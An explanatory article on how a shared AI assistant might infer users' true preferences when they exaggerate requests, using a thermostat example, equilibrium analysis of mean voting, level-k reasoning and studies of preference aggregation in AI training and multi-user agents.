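# AI assistants that expect users to exaggerate and discount what they say

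## What does it mean for an assistant to treat its users as strategic?

An AI assistant that serves several people at once has to combine their requests into one decision. A user who knows this has a reason to word a request for its effect on the decision rather than its accuracy, and economists call a user who does so strategic. One design for a shared assistant assumes that users are strategic. The assistant works out how a self-interested user would have distorted a request, corrects for the distortion, and acts on the preference it infers.

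Suppose an assistant controls a thermostat shared by three housemates. The first prefers 18 degrees, the second 21 and the third 23, and each wants the temperature as close as possible to their own preference. None of them knows the others' preferences, but each expects the other two to average 20 and assumes that the others reason from the same expectation. The assistant aims for the mean of the three true preferences, which is 20.67, but it has to rely on what the housemates tell it.

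Now the third housemate asks for 29 degrees. Nobody in the house wants 29 degrees, but the request makes sense if she believes the assistant averages the requests. She wants 23 and expects the other two requests to add up to 40. If she asks for 23, the thermostat goes to (40 + 23)/3 = 21. If she asks for 29, it goes to (40 + 29)/3 = 23.

A *credulous* assistant takes reports at face value and averages them, so it uses 29 as the housemate's entry. A *discounting* assistant infers the preference that would have led a self-interested housemate to ask for 29. Someone who wants temperature θ and expects the other two requests to total 40 will ask for r = 3θ − 40, so the assistant calculates θ = (r + 40)/3 and uses 23 instead of 29. With the other two entries held fixed, this six-degree difference changes the thermostat setting by two degrees.

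### The vocabulary

A housemate's *report* is what they tell the assistant about their preference, true or not. Their *ideal* is the temperature they would choose alone, which only they know. The third housemate's report is 29 and her ideal is 23.

*Exaggeration* means misreporting what you want in order to pull the outcome towards it. The report can be too low as well as too high, so the housemate who wants 18 exaggerates by asking for 14. Exaggeration has to be deliberate, so a housemate who asks for 29 because he misread the dial has only made a mistake.

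A *best response* is the report that serves a housemate best, given what that housemate expects of the others and of the assistant. If the third housemate expects the others to ask for 20 on average and the assistant to be credulous, her best response is 29, but it would be 25 if she expected the others to average 22.

A strategy is a plan for what to report for each ideal a person might have, and an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Under the credulous assistant, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, because the third housemate does better by switching to 29. In one equilibrium, everyone triples the distance between their ideal and 20, so the three ask for 14, 23 and 29. Each person still expects the others' requests to average 20, so no one expects to gain by changing strategy.

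*Level-k reasoning* is a model that does not require everyone's expectations to be consistent with each other. People at level 0 do not strategise, those at level 1 give a best response to level 0, those at level 2 give a best response to level 1, and so on. The third housemate asks for 23 at level 0 and 29 at level 1. With these numbers, she asks for 29 again at level 2 if the assistant stays credulous, because she expects the other housemates' level-1 requests to average 20, just as honest requests would.

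The *anchor* is the behaviour assumed of level 0, here honest reporting. If the anchor is wrong, the assistant can infer the wrong ideal. For example, if level-0 housemates in fact asked for one degree more than they wanted, a level-1 housemate with an ideal of 23 would ask for 27, and an assistant that still assumed honest reporting would infer an ideal of 22.33.

*Commitment* is the assistant's ability to bind itself to a rule before it sees the reports. Without it, an assistant may promise the housemates to take every report at face value, but when one of them asks for 29 and the assistant has good reason to think that person wants 23, its own aim gives it a reason to break the promise. An assistant with commitment keeps the promise, so the housemates can plan around it.

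A rule is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium under it, and *strategyproof* if honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others report. Averaging is neither. Taking the middle report is strategyproof. For example, if the other two ask for 18 and 21, the third housemate gets 21 whether she asks for 23 or 29. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) draws the same contrast between the average and the median, using people who rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10. One rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own view, but the median stays at 6 whatever she reports.

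Every strategyproof rule is also incentive-compatible, since if honesty is a person's best choice whatever the others report, it is also their best choice when the others are honest. *The Alignment Game* (2025) uses this step in a two-party model. It proves that neither party can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports, and concludes that honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. An incentive-compatible rule may not be strategyproof, because under some rules honesty is best only for a person who expects the others to be honest too. The revelation principle is the theorem that any equilibrium outcome of any rule can also be reached by a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium.

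### Three things that resemble exaggeration

What people say can differ from what they want for reasons other than strategy. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists strategic behaviour as one of four reasons why choices may not reveal preferences, along with habit, cognitive limits such as fatigue, and the influence of context. An assistant that discounts what users say assumes the reason is strategic. Three other explanations for an extreme report are easy to confuse with strategic exaggeration.

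One is hyperbole. A housemate comes in from the rain and tells the assistant to put the heating on 40. He expects any listener to understand that he is cold, and he does not want 40 degrees. The assistant still has to correct for the exaggeration, but it should do so from knowledge of how people talk. The formula above would wrongly treat 40 as a considered wish for 26.67. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic addresses the ordinary version of this problem by asking Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". That advice does not presuppose that the user is trying to gain at someone else's expense.

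A different case is people who habitually give high marks to everything. Community Notes, which lets users of a social network rate explanatory notes on posts, adjusts for this. In Stanford's description of the model, a rating is the sum of several terms, including how positive the rater generally is, how good the note is, and how well the two match ideologically. The system estimates these terms from many ratings and selects notes using only the quality term. This corrects what raters report fairly heavily, but it doesn't require a theory of what they are trying to achieve.

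A habit and a strategy also behave differently when circumstances change. The third housemate's best response falls from 29 to 25 if she comes to expect that the others like it warmer, whereas a housemate who always adds six degrees to what he wants keeps adding six. An assistant that saw the same people decide together many times could use this difference to tell a habit from a strategy, but it couldn't do so from a single request.

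Discounting can also misjudge people with unusually strong preferences. If a housemate with poor circulation has a true ideal of 29, her honest report is the same number that a strategic housemate with an ideal of 23 would send. A discounting assistant that has only the number must treat the two women alike, so it concludes that the honest one wants 23. To tell them apart, it would need other evidence, such as what each woman sets when she has the house to herself. A single temperature also cannot express how much a person minds missing her ideal. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* asks whether behavioural corrections in general might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse them to get rid of inconvenient feedback. Both worries apply to discounting, since the person whose report is discounted may have said nothing false.

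### Where the problem arises in AI

The clearest case is an assistant shared by a group. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) presented a feature that let several people talk with ChatGPT in one conversation, and suggested using it to find a restaurant that suits everyone or to settle a friendly debate. In both situations, a participant can gain by exaggerating. Users could no longer create or join group chats from July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Meanwhile, shared assistants have moved into offices. Fortune (2026) reported in June on Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that gives all of a company's staff access to a single Claude "identity" in Slack, where anyone in a channel can steer its work.

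The problem also arises in training. Developers commonly adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who cares how the model turns out has the same motive to exaggerate as the housemate. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), existing methods that adaptively combine crowdworkers' feedback largely assume truthful reporting, although some recent methods pay workers in ways meant to reward honesty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) says that conventional algorithms for learning from preferences are not strictly strategyproof, and offers a method with a weaker guarantee that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

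The strategic party may be software. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents submitted rankings to procedures that pair participants with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which is not strategyproof, agents that misreported got partners they preferred to the ones they would have had if everyone had been truthful.

Research on assistants with several users has mostly not examined whether they treat those users as strategic. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three current models two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. The study focused on cases where two standard rules disagreed, one picking the option with the highest total rating and the other picking the option whose lower rating is highest. When the request left open who should settle the trade-off, the models recommended one option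 in 93 to 98 per cent of these cases, and how often their choices matched each rule varied from model to model. A user planning to exaggerate to one of these models would therefore have to guess how it combines ratings before deciding what ratings to report. Du takes the ratings as given, so the experiment cannot show how the models would handle a rating that seemed suspicious.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. It describes the shared assistant as an agent with several principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, as does earlier work on multi-principal assistance games. Each principal has an authority level, some private information, and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it suits that person. The agent should choose the action with the highest weighted sum of utilities, subject to hard limits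 on whose orders take precedence and who may see what. In the thermostat example, if the housemates have equal weights and each one's utility falls with the square of the distance from their ideal temperature, the best setting is the mean of the ideals, 20.67.

The frame leaves open how the agent learns the utilities, and the accompanying benchmark, Muses-Bench, does not address this. Yang and colleagues fix weights and utilities in advance, and say that they test compliance with explicit policies and leave general preference aggregation to future work. They tested 26 models on three kinds of task. In the first, users of different rank give conflicting instructions, and the scores measure whether the model picks the right ones to follow and carries them out. In the second, the model guards a restricted resource, and the scores measure whether it refuses unauthorised people and still serves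 authorised ones. In the third, the model has to find a meeting time that satisfies every required participant.

Some simulated users in the second task of Muses-Bench falsely claim to have authorisation, which the model can check against a list of authorised names, but no such list exists for what people want. In half of the meeting scenarios, participants hold back constraints until the model asks for them, so the model starts with incomplete information rather than exaggerated claims. A participant who called Wednesday impossible when it was merely inconvenient would be a fair test of the housemates' problem, but no score in the benchmark measures whether a model notices such exaggeration.

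The results still bear on how practical discounting would be. The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1 per cent of conversations. When a single organiser spoke for everyone and all the constraints stayed the same, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models tested this way. These systems evidently find it hard to keep track of who wants what even when nobody exaggerates. A discounting assistant would also have to work out what each person expects from the others and from the assistant.

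No known public documentation describes a deployed assistant that discounts exaggeration in this sense, so for now the design is best regarded as a theoretical proposal. OpenAI's announcement of group chats describes how ChatGPT decides when to speak and when to stay quiet, but does not mention users who overstate their wishes. Anthropic's approach is, if anything, the opposite, since it tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Community Notes is perhaps the most similar system in use, though it corrects for temperament and ideology.

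## Why do people exaggerate to an assistant that averages their requests?

Under a credulous assistant, a housemate who wants to shift the temperature by one degree has to shift her report by three, because the assistant averages it with two others. If she expects the others to push the temperature the other way, she has to exaggerate more to offset them. How much the housemates exaggerate depends on what they know about each other and on the range of the dial.

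To see where the exaggeration stops, suppose that the three housemates know one another's ideals of 18, 21 and 23, but the assistant still does not. Suppose also that the dial accepts only reports from 15 to 25.

Call a housemate's ideal temperature θ and the sum of the other two reports S. As before, reporting 3θ − S would bring the thermostat to her ideal, but the dial only runs from 15 to 25. If 3θ − S is below 15, the house will be too warm for her whatever she reports, so her best response is 15, which brings it closest to her ideal. If 3θ − S is above 25, the house will be too cold, so her best response is 25. Otherwise, her best response is 3θ − S.

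Now let the housemates start from honesty and take turns to revise their reports.

| Turn | Who revises | 3θ − S | Reports after the turn | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | | 18, 21, 23 | 20.67 |
| 1 | first | 54 − 44 = 10 | 15, 21, 23 | 19.67 |
| 2 | middle | 63 − 38 = 25 | 15, 25, 23 | 21 |
| 3 | third | 69 − 40 = 29 | 15, 25, 25 | 21.67 |
| 4 | first | 54 − 50 = 4 | 15, 25, 25 | 21.67 |
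| 5 | middle | 63 − 40 = 23 | 15, 23, 25 | 21 |

After the fifth turn, the reports are 15, 23 and 25, and the temperature is 21. This is an equilibrium because nobody can get a temperature they prefer by changing their report. The first housemate would ask for 6 and the third for 31 if they could, but the dial only goes from 15 to 25.

The middle housemate gets exactly the temperature he wants by asking for 23. If he honestly asked for 21, the thermostat would go to 20.33. The first housemate ends up three degrees too warm, but he has no reason to stop exaggerating, because an honest report of 18 would raise the temperature to 22.

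The exaggerations largely cancel, so the temperature ends up only a third of a degree from the average of the temperatures people actually want. The gap can be larger in other groups, but Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculate in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that in a large population it is at most about 0.21 of the length of the scale, or roughly two degrees on this dial.

Renault and Trannoy also give a formula for the equilibrium outcome. It is the median of five temperatures, which are the three ideals (18, 21 and 23) and the two averages that are possible when everyone asks for one end of the dial or the other, but not all for the same end. Those averages are 18.33, if one person asks for 25 and two ask for 15, and 21.67, if two ask for 25 and one for 15. The median of the five is 21. An assistant could apply the formula to people's reports itself, which is one way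 to ensure that nobody loses by being honest.

### Why at most one report stays off the limits

In the example, two of the three housemates finish at an end of the dial. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for any number of people. In its model, each person wants a weighted average of everyone's reports to be as close as possible to a personal target, and every report must lie within fixed limits. If the targets all differ, then at any equilibrium in which people do not randomise, at most one person's report is strictly inside the limits. If there is such a person, the average equals that person's target.

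Someone whose report is inside the limits can raise or lower the average slightly by changing her report. If the average were not already at her target, she could bring it closer, and her report would not be a best response. So at equilibrium the average equals her target. This means two people with different targets cannot both report inside the limits, because the average cannot equal both targets.

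The condition that targets differ matters. If two housemates wanted 21 and the third wanted 23, the third would ask for 25, and the other two would only need their requests to add up to 38 to bring the average to 21. They could ask for 19 each, or for 18 and 20, and nobody would gain by changing their request.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, credit the result for a single dial to a 2005 paper by Renault and Trannoy. They also give a version for groups that divide a budget among several projects. In equilibrium, at most one person proposes to give every project some money. But there can be several equilibria, and some are inefficient, meaning that another division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

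Wu and colleagues add an explanation of why taking turns leads to an equilibrium at all. They find a single function of the reports that keeps score for everybody. For the three housemates it is

φ = m² − (2/3)(18r₁ + 21r₂ + 23r₃),

where m is the average of the reports r₁, r₂ and r₃. When one housemate revises a report, φ changes by exactly as much as the squared distance between the temperature and that housemate's ideal. In the first turn above, the first housemate's squared distance falls from 7.11 to 2.78, and φ falls by the same 4.33. Every revision that helps the person who makes it lowers φ, so the housemates cannot go round in circles. The function is also convex, which rules out their getting stuck anywhere but at its minimum, and the minimum is an equilibrium.

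This process requires less knowledge than the example assumed. Wu and colleagues point out that each person responds to the others' latest reports and does not need to know their targets. Housemates who can see the dial settings the others request could therefore reach 15, 23 and 25 without learning what the others really want.

The person who gets her way may even appear to want the opposite. In one of the paper's examples, two people report numbers from 0 to 6 and the outcome is the average. One wants 1 and the other wants 2, both below the midpoint. At equilibrium the first reports 0 and the second reports 4, so the average is 2. An observer who took the second person's report at face value would think she wanted a high number.

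### Why only limits stop the escalation

Without limits on the dial, the housemates would never stop changing their reports. Each housemate's best response is whatever report brings the total of all three to three times their own ideal. The first housemate needs a total of 54, the middle one 63 and the third 69, so no set of reports can satisfy all three.

Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, established this for a model in which people also have private information. One of their illustrations is a hiring committee whose members each assess a different quality of the candidate and report a score. The chair averages the scores. Every member wants the result to reflect the true average, plus or minus a personal bias, and everyone knows everyone else's bias. For a committee of n people, a member with bias k who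 faced no limits would shift her score by

nk + (the total amount by which she expects the others to understate).

Rausser and colleagues call the first term exaggeration and the second counter-exaggeration. Suppose there are two members, a woman who wants the result a point too high and a man who wants it a point too low. If he is honest, she adds 2 points to her score, which raises the average by 1. He responds by subtracting 4 from his, she then adds 6, he subtracts 8, and so on. Rausser and colleagues prove that if members can report any number, there is no equilibrium in which their strategies are non-random. If scores are limited to a range, there is exactly one such equilibrium, and in it all members, with at most one exception, report the highest or lowest allowed score for some of the qualities they might observe.

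Requests escalate endlessly only if people know that they disagree. In the earlier version of the thermostat example, the housemates reached an equilibrium of 14, 23 and 29 on an unlimited dial because they had no idea who would push the temperature up or down. Each expected the others' requests to average 20, so each could expect to get exactly the temperature they wanted. Rausser and colleagues make the same observation about earlier models of averaging, in which people are alike before they learn their private information. Such people exaggerate to make up for their small share of the average, but they have no known opponent to offset.

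Rausser and colleagues find that tightening the limits on what people can report does not help. In a symmetric version of their model, once the range of allowed reports covers everything a person could truthfully say, widening it further leaves everybody exactly as well off. People held back by one of the limits misreport by that much more. If the range is too narrow to cover all truthful reports, widening it makes people better off. The thermostat behaves similarly. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, the equilibrium reports are 10, 23 and 30, and if it runs from 0 to 40, they are 0, 23 and 40. The temperature is 21 in both cases.

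It does matter whether the limits favour one side. Suppose the dial starts at 15 but has no upper limit. The first two housemates both ask for 15, the third asks for 39, and the average is the 23 degrees she wanted. Rausser and colleagues prove more generally that when only the lower limit ever binds, the member with the greatest upward bias gets her preferred result on average. A designer who picks the ends of a scale for convenience may therefore be deciding whose exaggeration succeeds.

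Larger groups are also more prone to extreme reports. In a group of ten, each report carries a tenth of the weight, so someone who wants to move the average by one degree has to move her own report by ten. If the dial covers only ten degrees, she will usually end up reporting its highest or lowest setting.

Averaging is nevertheless common outside AI. Rausser and colleagues mention online reviews and LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Banks had a stake in the result, and accusations of manipulation led to large settlements. Yet the reforms being discussed when the paper appeared included no procedure for inferring a bank's real information from its submission, which is what a discounting assistant tries to do. Rausser and colleagues say plain averaging persists partly because many organisations that collect reports have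 to provide a passive service and may not second-guess the people who submit them.

### Do people really exaggerate this much?

The theory assumes that people find their best response, but experiments suggest they do so only some of the time. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, assigned participants preferences over the quantity of a public good and had them vote on it, with the mean vote setting the quantity. According to Renault and Trannoy's summary, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the outcome fell between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced.

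Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five people divide a fixed budget among three projects. Under the mean rule, participants largely made the extreme proposals that theory predicts when the best strategy was easy to see, but did so less when it was harder to work out. Puppe and Rollmann cite Marchese and Montefiori's experiment as consistent with their own, a reading more favourable to the theory than Renault and Trannoy's. The two readings are compatible if many people exaggerate but few exaggerate as much as they can. In that case, an assistant that treated every user as a perfect strategist would correct their reports too much.

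A French training tax also provides some evidence. Firms pay the tax but choose which schools and programmes receive their money, and Renault and Trannoy show that this amounts to a weighted average vote on how to divide the total. Firms may split their payment but typically give all of it to one institution, as the theory predicts. This evidence is weaker than the experiments, because a small firm might name a single school just to save trouble.

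### When the assistant learns from ratings

A developer who trains a model on people's ratings may never explicitly average anything. Wu and colleagues therefore simulated a simple version of such training to see whether their theory still applied. Two simulated raters each compared 10,000 pairs of answers. Each answer was a number between −10 and 10, and a rater tended to prefer the one closer to their ideal, with some randomness. The training algorithm looked for the single ideal that best explained all 20,000 comparisons.

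The raters' true ideals were −0.1 and 0.3, and they could pretend to have any ideal between −1 and 1. When both were honest, the algorithm arrived at 0.103, almost exactly the average. The first rater then relabelled her pairs as if her ideal were −0.536, which brought the result down to −0.101. The second rater responded by labelling as if his ideal were 1, but this raised the result only to 0.209, short of the 0.3 he wanted. When the first rater moved her pretended ideal to −1, the result fell to 0.024. Neither could then bring it any closer to their own ideal, so two raters with fairly similar, moderate views ended up labelling the data as if their views were at opposite extremes.

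The simulation shows that an algorithm can reward exaggeration the way an average does, even if its code contains no averaging step. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The first rater could see all the training data and rerun the training to find her best lie, and real raters can usually do neither. The model also had to learn only one number.

Researchers have proposed averaging for much more serious questions than room temperature. The Moral Machine, an online study, asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested in 2018 using such answers to infer how much weight each person gives to features of the situation, such as the ages of those at risk, and then averaging the weights across the population. The car would score each option with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest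 score.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this proposal for a population split into a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights form a vector of length one, which can be pictured as an arrow. Only the direction of the averaged arrow affects the car's choices, since doubling every weight would leave the ranking of the options unchanged. They measured how often each group gets its way when the two disagree.

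Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population and the two arrows are at right angles, the paper's model implies that it wins about 26 per cent of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 13 per cent.

When both groups are strategic, the majority can always choose a report that brings the averaged arrow exactly into line with its own true preferences. It has more weight, so it can cancel any sideways pull from the minority by shifting its own report slightly the other way. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium without randomisation, but such an equilibrium does not always exist. With a 30 per cent minority, the arrows must be less than about 155 degrees apart for one to exist, and with a 45 per cent minority,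 less than about 125 degrees. When groups of similar size want nearly opposite things, each keeps finding a reason to change its report.

This result does not hold for the thermostat. Suppose that 60 per cent of a large household wants 18 degrees and 40 per cent wants 23. At equilibrium the majority asks for 15, the minority asks for 25, and the temperature is 19. The majority would like it cooler, but 15 is the dial's lowest setting, so the minority gains one degree. Renault and Trannoy regard averaging as better than majority voting at producing compromises in a polarised society. The two papers' conclusions are closer than they appear, because the dial's limits stop the majority from fully offsetting the minority, whereas in the Moral Machine proposal the majority always has room to do so.

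### What an assistant can infer from a report of 15

The three housemates have settled on requests of 15, 23 and 25. Suppose the assistant knows that they are strategic and have reached an equilibrium, and it tries to infer their ideal temperatures so that it can set the thermostat to the average of those ideals, 20.67.

It can do this for the middle housemate. His report is inside the limits, so his ideal must equal the outcome, 21. The first housemate's report is less informative. A housemate reports 15 whenever 3θ − S is 15 or less. The other two reports add up to 48, so anyone whose ideal is at most (15 + 48)/3 = 21 would report 15, whether they wanted 15 or 20.9. Likewise, a report of 25 implies only that the third housemate's ideal is at least 21.

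The correction that turned a request for 29 into an ideal of 23 on the unlimited dial does not help here. Applied to these reports, it averages all three, which gives 21 for every housemate. That is correct for the middle housemate, but for the other two it is only the boundary of what they might want. The average of the three corrected figures is also 21, so the discounting assistant would leave the thermostat where the credulous one had put it.

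If the assistant knows only that ideals lie somewhere on the dial, the true average could be anywhere from 19 to 22.33. A better formula would not narrow this range, because any formula gives the same answer for the same three reports. A wider dial would not narrow it either, since on a dial from 10 to 30, a report of 10 would again imply only that the ideal is at most 21.

Rausser and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their committees. A shift of known size does no harm by itself, because anyone who knows the strategies can subtract it. Information disappears when people with different things to say all report the same limit. From the first housemate's report, the assistant can still tell which side of 21 he is on, but not how much cooler he would like the house to be.

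## How can an assistant infer preferences by guessing how many steps ahead users think?

On a dial that runs from 15 to 25, housemates with different ideals can send the same report. If the dial has no limits and the ideals are private again, each ideal produces a different report. An assistant that knows how a housemate chose her report can then work back to what she wants. One way to describe her strategy is level-k reasoning, which reduces it to a single number, her level.

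The assistant starts from an anchor in which users report honestly and the assistant believes them. It works out what a user at each level would report for each possible ideal. It then estimates the current user's level and uses that level's formula to work backwards from her report to her ideal.

The formulas are simplest when written as distances from 20, the average that each housemate expects of the other two. Level-1 users triple their distance, as before, and ask for 14, 23 and 29. An assistant that divides each distance by three recovers their true preferences of 18, 21 and 23.

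A level-2 user expects the assistant to make that correction. It will divide her distance by three to correct it and by three again when it averages, so she multiplies by nine. At level 2, the housemates ask for 2, 29 and 47. In general, a user at level k with ideal θ reports

r = 20 + 3ᵏ(θ − 20),

and an assistant that assumes level k infers

θ = 20 + (r − 20)/3ᵏ.

In a household of n people, n replaces 3 in both formulas. The table gives the ideal the assistant infers for the third housemate, who really wants 23.

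| Her true level and report | Assistant assumes level 0 | Assumes level 1 | Assumes level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, asks for 23 | 23 | 21 | 20.33 |
| Level 1, asks for 29 | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| Level 2, asks for 47 | 47 | 29 | 23 |

For each level the assistant is off, its inferred distance from 20 is wrong by a factor of three. If it places her one level too low, it overshoots her ideal by six degrees, but if it places her one level too high, it falls short by only two. The same pattern holds for the whole house. If all three housemates are at level 1, the right temperature is 20.67, but an assistant that assumes level 0 sets 22 and one that assumes level 2 sets 20.22. Overestimating the level therefore causes a smaller error than underestimating it by the same amount, but an assistant that assumes very high levels leaves the temperature near 20 whatever anyone asks for.

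### Estimating a user's level

An assistant cannot tell a user's level from a single report. A request for 29 could come from an honest user who wants 29 or a level-1 user who wants 23, and now also from a level-2 user who wants 21. One person in this house fits the second description, and another fits the third.

The assistant can still weigh the possibilities if it knows roughly which temperatures people like and how common each level is. Suppose that ideals follow a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of three degrees, and that levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally common. Hardly anyone wants 29, so level 0 is unlikely. More people want 21 than 23, but level-2 users spread their reports three times as widely as level-1 users, so a report of 29 is less likely to come from them. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of about 3.5 per cent for level 0, 63.5 per cent for level 1 and 33 per cent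 for level 2. The average of the three candidate ideals, weighted by these probabilities, is 22.55. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) similarly uses Bayesian estimation to sort the players of a number-guessing game by the strategy behind their guesses.

Watching the same three people for longer in the same situation would not help, because the third housemate would keep asking for 29. The assistant needs to see her in a situation where her choice would differ depending on her level. If it has seen her choose 23 when she was home alone, it can tell that she triples her distance from 20 when the others are home, which puts her at level 1.

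The assistant could infer her level from a change in group size even if it had never seen her alone. When one housemate is away, leaving two people, each level multiplies her distance from 20 by two instead of three. At level 0 she would ask for 23 on both kinds of evening. At level 1 she would ask for 26 in a pair and 29 in a group of three, so her distance from 20 would grow by half. At level 2 she would ask for 32 and 47, and her distance would more than double. The assistant can work out her level from the ratio of the distances, and then use her level to find her ideal. This assumes that she thinks equally far ahead on both evenings and expects whoever is there to average 20.

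### When different levels look the same

All these methods work only if different levels produce different behaviour. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) states this as a formal condition. A game distinguishes levels up to K if the actions a⁽⁰⁾, a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᴷ⁾ are all different, where a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action of a level-k player.

Some games fail the condition as early as level 2. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's examples, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player's best response is to claim everything else, and a level-2 player's best response is to claim the original bundle. Level-2 players therefore behave exactly like level-0 players, whatever their preferences.

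The thermostat also fails to distinguish levels if the assistant is certain to stay credulous, since users with the same ideal temperature then send the same report at level 1 and above. This is harmless because the assistant infers the same ideal from that report whichever of those levels it assumes. The dial's limits cause a bigger problem. On a dial from 15 to 25, someone who wants 21 asks for 21 at level 0, 23 at level 1, and 25 at level 2 and above, while someone who wants 23 asks for 25 at level 1. The assistant therefore can't determine the user's level or ideal temperature from a request for 25 alone.

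Zhang and Sarkar point out that every scale with a finite number of settings eventually runs out of new actions. A designer can delay this but not prevent it, because each level's action determines the next level's, so the sequence repeats forever once any action recurs.

Their condition is also easier to meet than the one an assistant needs. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the level is the only unknown. The assistant knows neither the level nor the ideal. On the unlimited dial, each level produces a different report for any given ideal except 20, but a report of 29 could still come from several combinations of level and ideal.

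Inferring preferences can become impossible if users may also have other motives, such as a wish for privacy. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) study a woman who chooses among political blogs and knows that someone is watching. A level-0 chooser considers only which blog she prefers, a level-1 chooser also cares what her choices reveal about her tastes, and a level-2 chooser also cares what they reveal about her wish for privacy. The paper assumes only that she prefers to reveal less and has a stable ranking of the blogs themselves. It proves that at every level above 0, any pattern of choices is compatible with any ranking, so the observer learns nothing about which blogs she likes.

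The theorem is about privacy, not exaggeration, but it identifies why the thermostat formulas work. They assume that each housemate wants only a temperature close to her ideal, which rules out most explanations of a report before the assistant has seen any data. Cummings and colleagues find something similar. If the chooser subtracts a fixed amount from the value of the blog for every comparison she reveals, some patterns of choice become impossible and the observer can begin to learn. The thermostat formulas would fail for a housemate who asks for less heat because she doesn't want to seem extravagant, since they have no term for that motive.

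### How many steps do people take?

Most of the evidence comes from guessing games. In the best-known one, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, they average 50, so level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players guess 22 and level-3 players guess 15. Repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0, the equilibrium. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people in experiments most often make the level-1 and level-2 guesses.

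*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Rosemarie Nagel's pioneering 1995 experiment, no participant chose 0 in the first round and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. First guesses in the two-thirds version clustered near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Most people miss the equilibrium even when it takes little reasoning to find. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so nobody can do better than guess 0. In a 2008 study that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making guessed 0.

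One guess, like one thermostat request, is weak evidence of a person's level. In a 2006 study, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford therefore had each participant play 16 different two-person guessing games, with payoffs varied so that people at different levels would make clearly different series of guesses. According to Zhang and Sarkar's survey of earlier work, people think fewer than two steps ahead on average in these games.

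In 2012, Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in which the anchor is hard to dispute. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who does not think strategically asks for 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. About three-quarters of the participants chose 17, 18 or 19, and most of those chose 17 or 18. So they reasoned somewhat more deeply than the guessing games suggest, though a person may also pick 17 on a hunch.

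In the experiments closest to the thermostat example, one person has a reason to inflate a message. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang published one such experiment in 2006. A sender learned a number and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action. The sender often wanted a higher action than the receiver did. The messages carried more information than the equilibrium allows, and the receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Level-k reasoning with an honest anchor can account for this, because a message inflated by a limited number of steps still carries information about the truth.

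In 2010, Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tracked senders' eyes as they looked over the payoffs, and found that their eye movements fitted a level-k model. Using the message and the eye movements together, the researchers could predict the true number about twice as often as would be possible in equilibrium. They calculated that receivers who used both could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more. This is good evidence that discounting can work on real people. However, the method required a laboratory eye tracker, which an assistant such as a thermostat would not have, and the researchers made their inferences afterwards, when senders could no longer respond to them.

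A level measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Georganas, Healy and Weber, which found that people's strategic sophistication varies from one family of games to the next. An assistant therefore could not safely measure its users' levels with a guessing game and use the results to interpret what they say about the heating.

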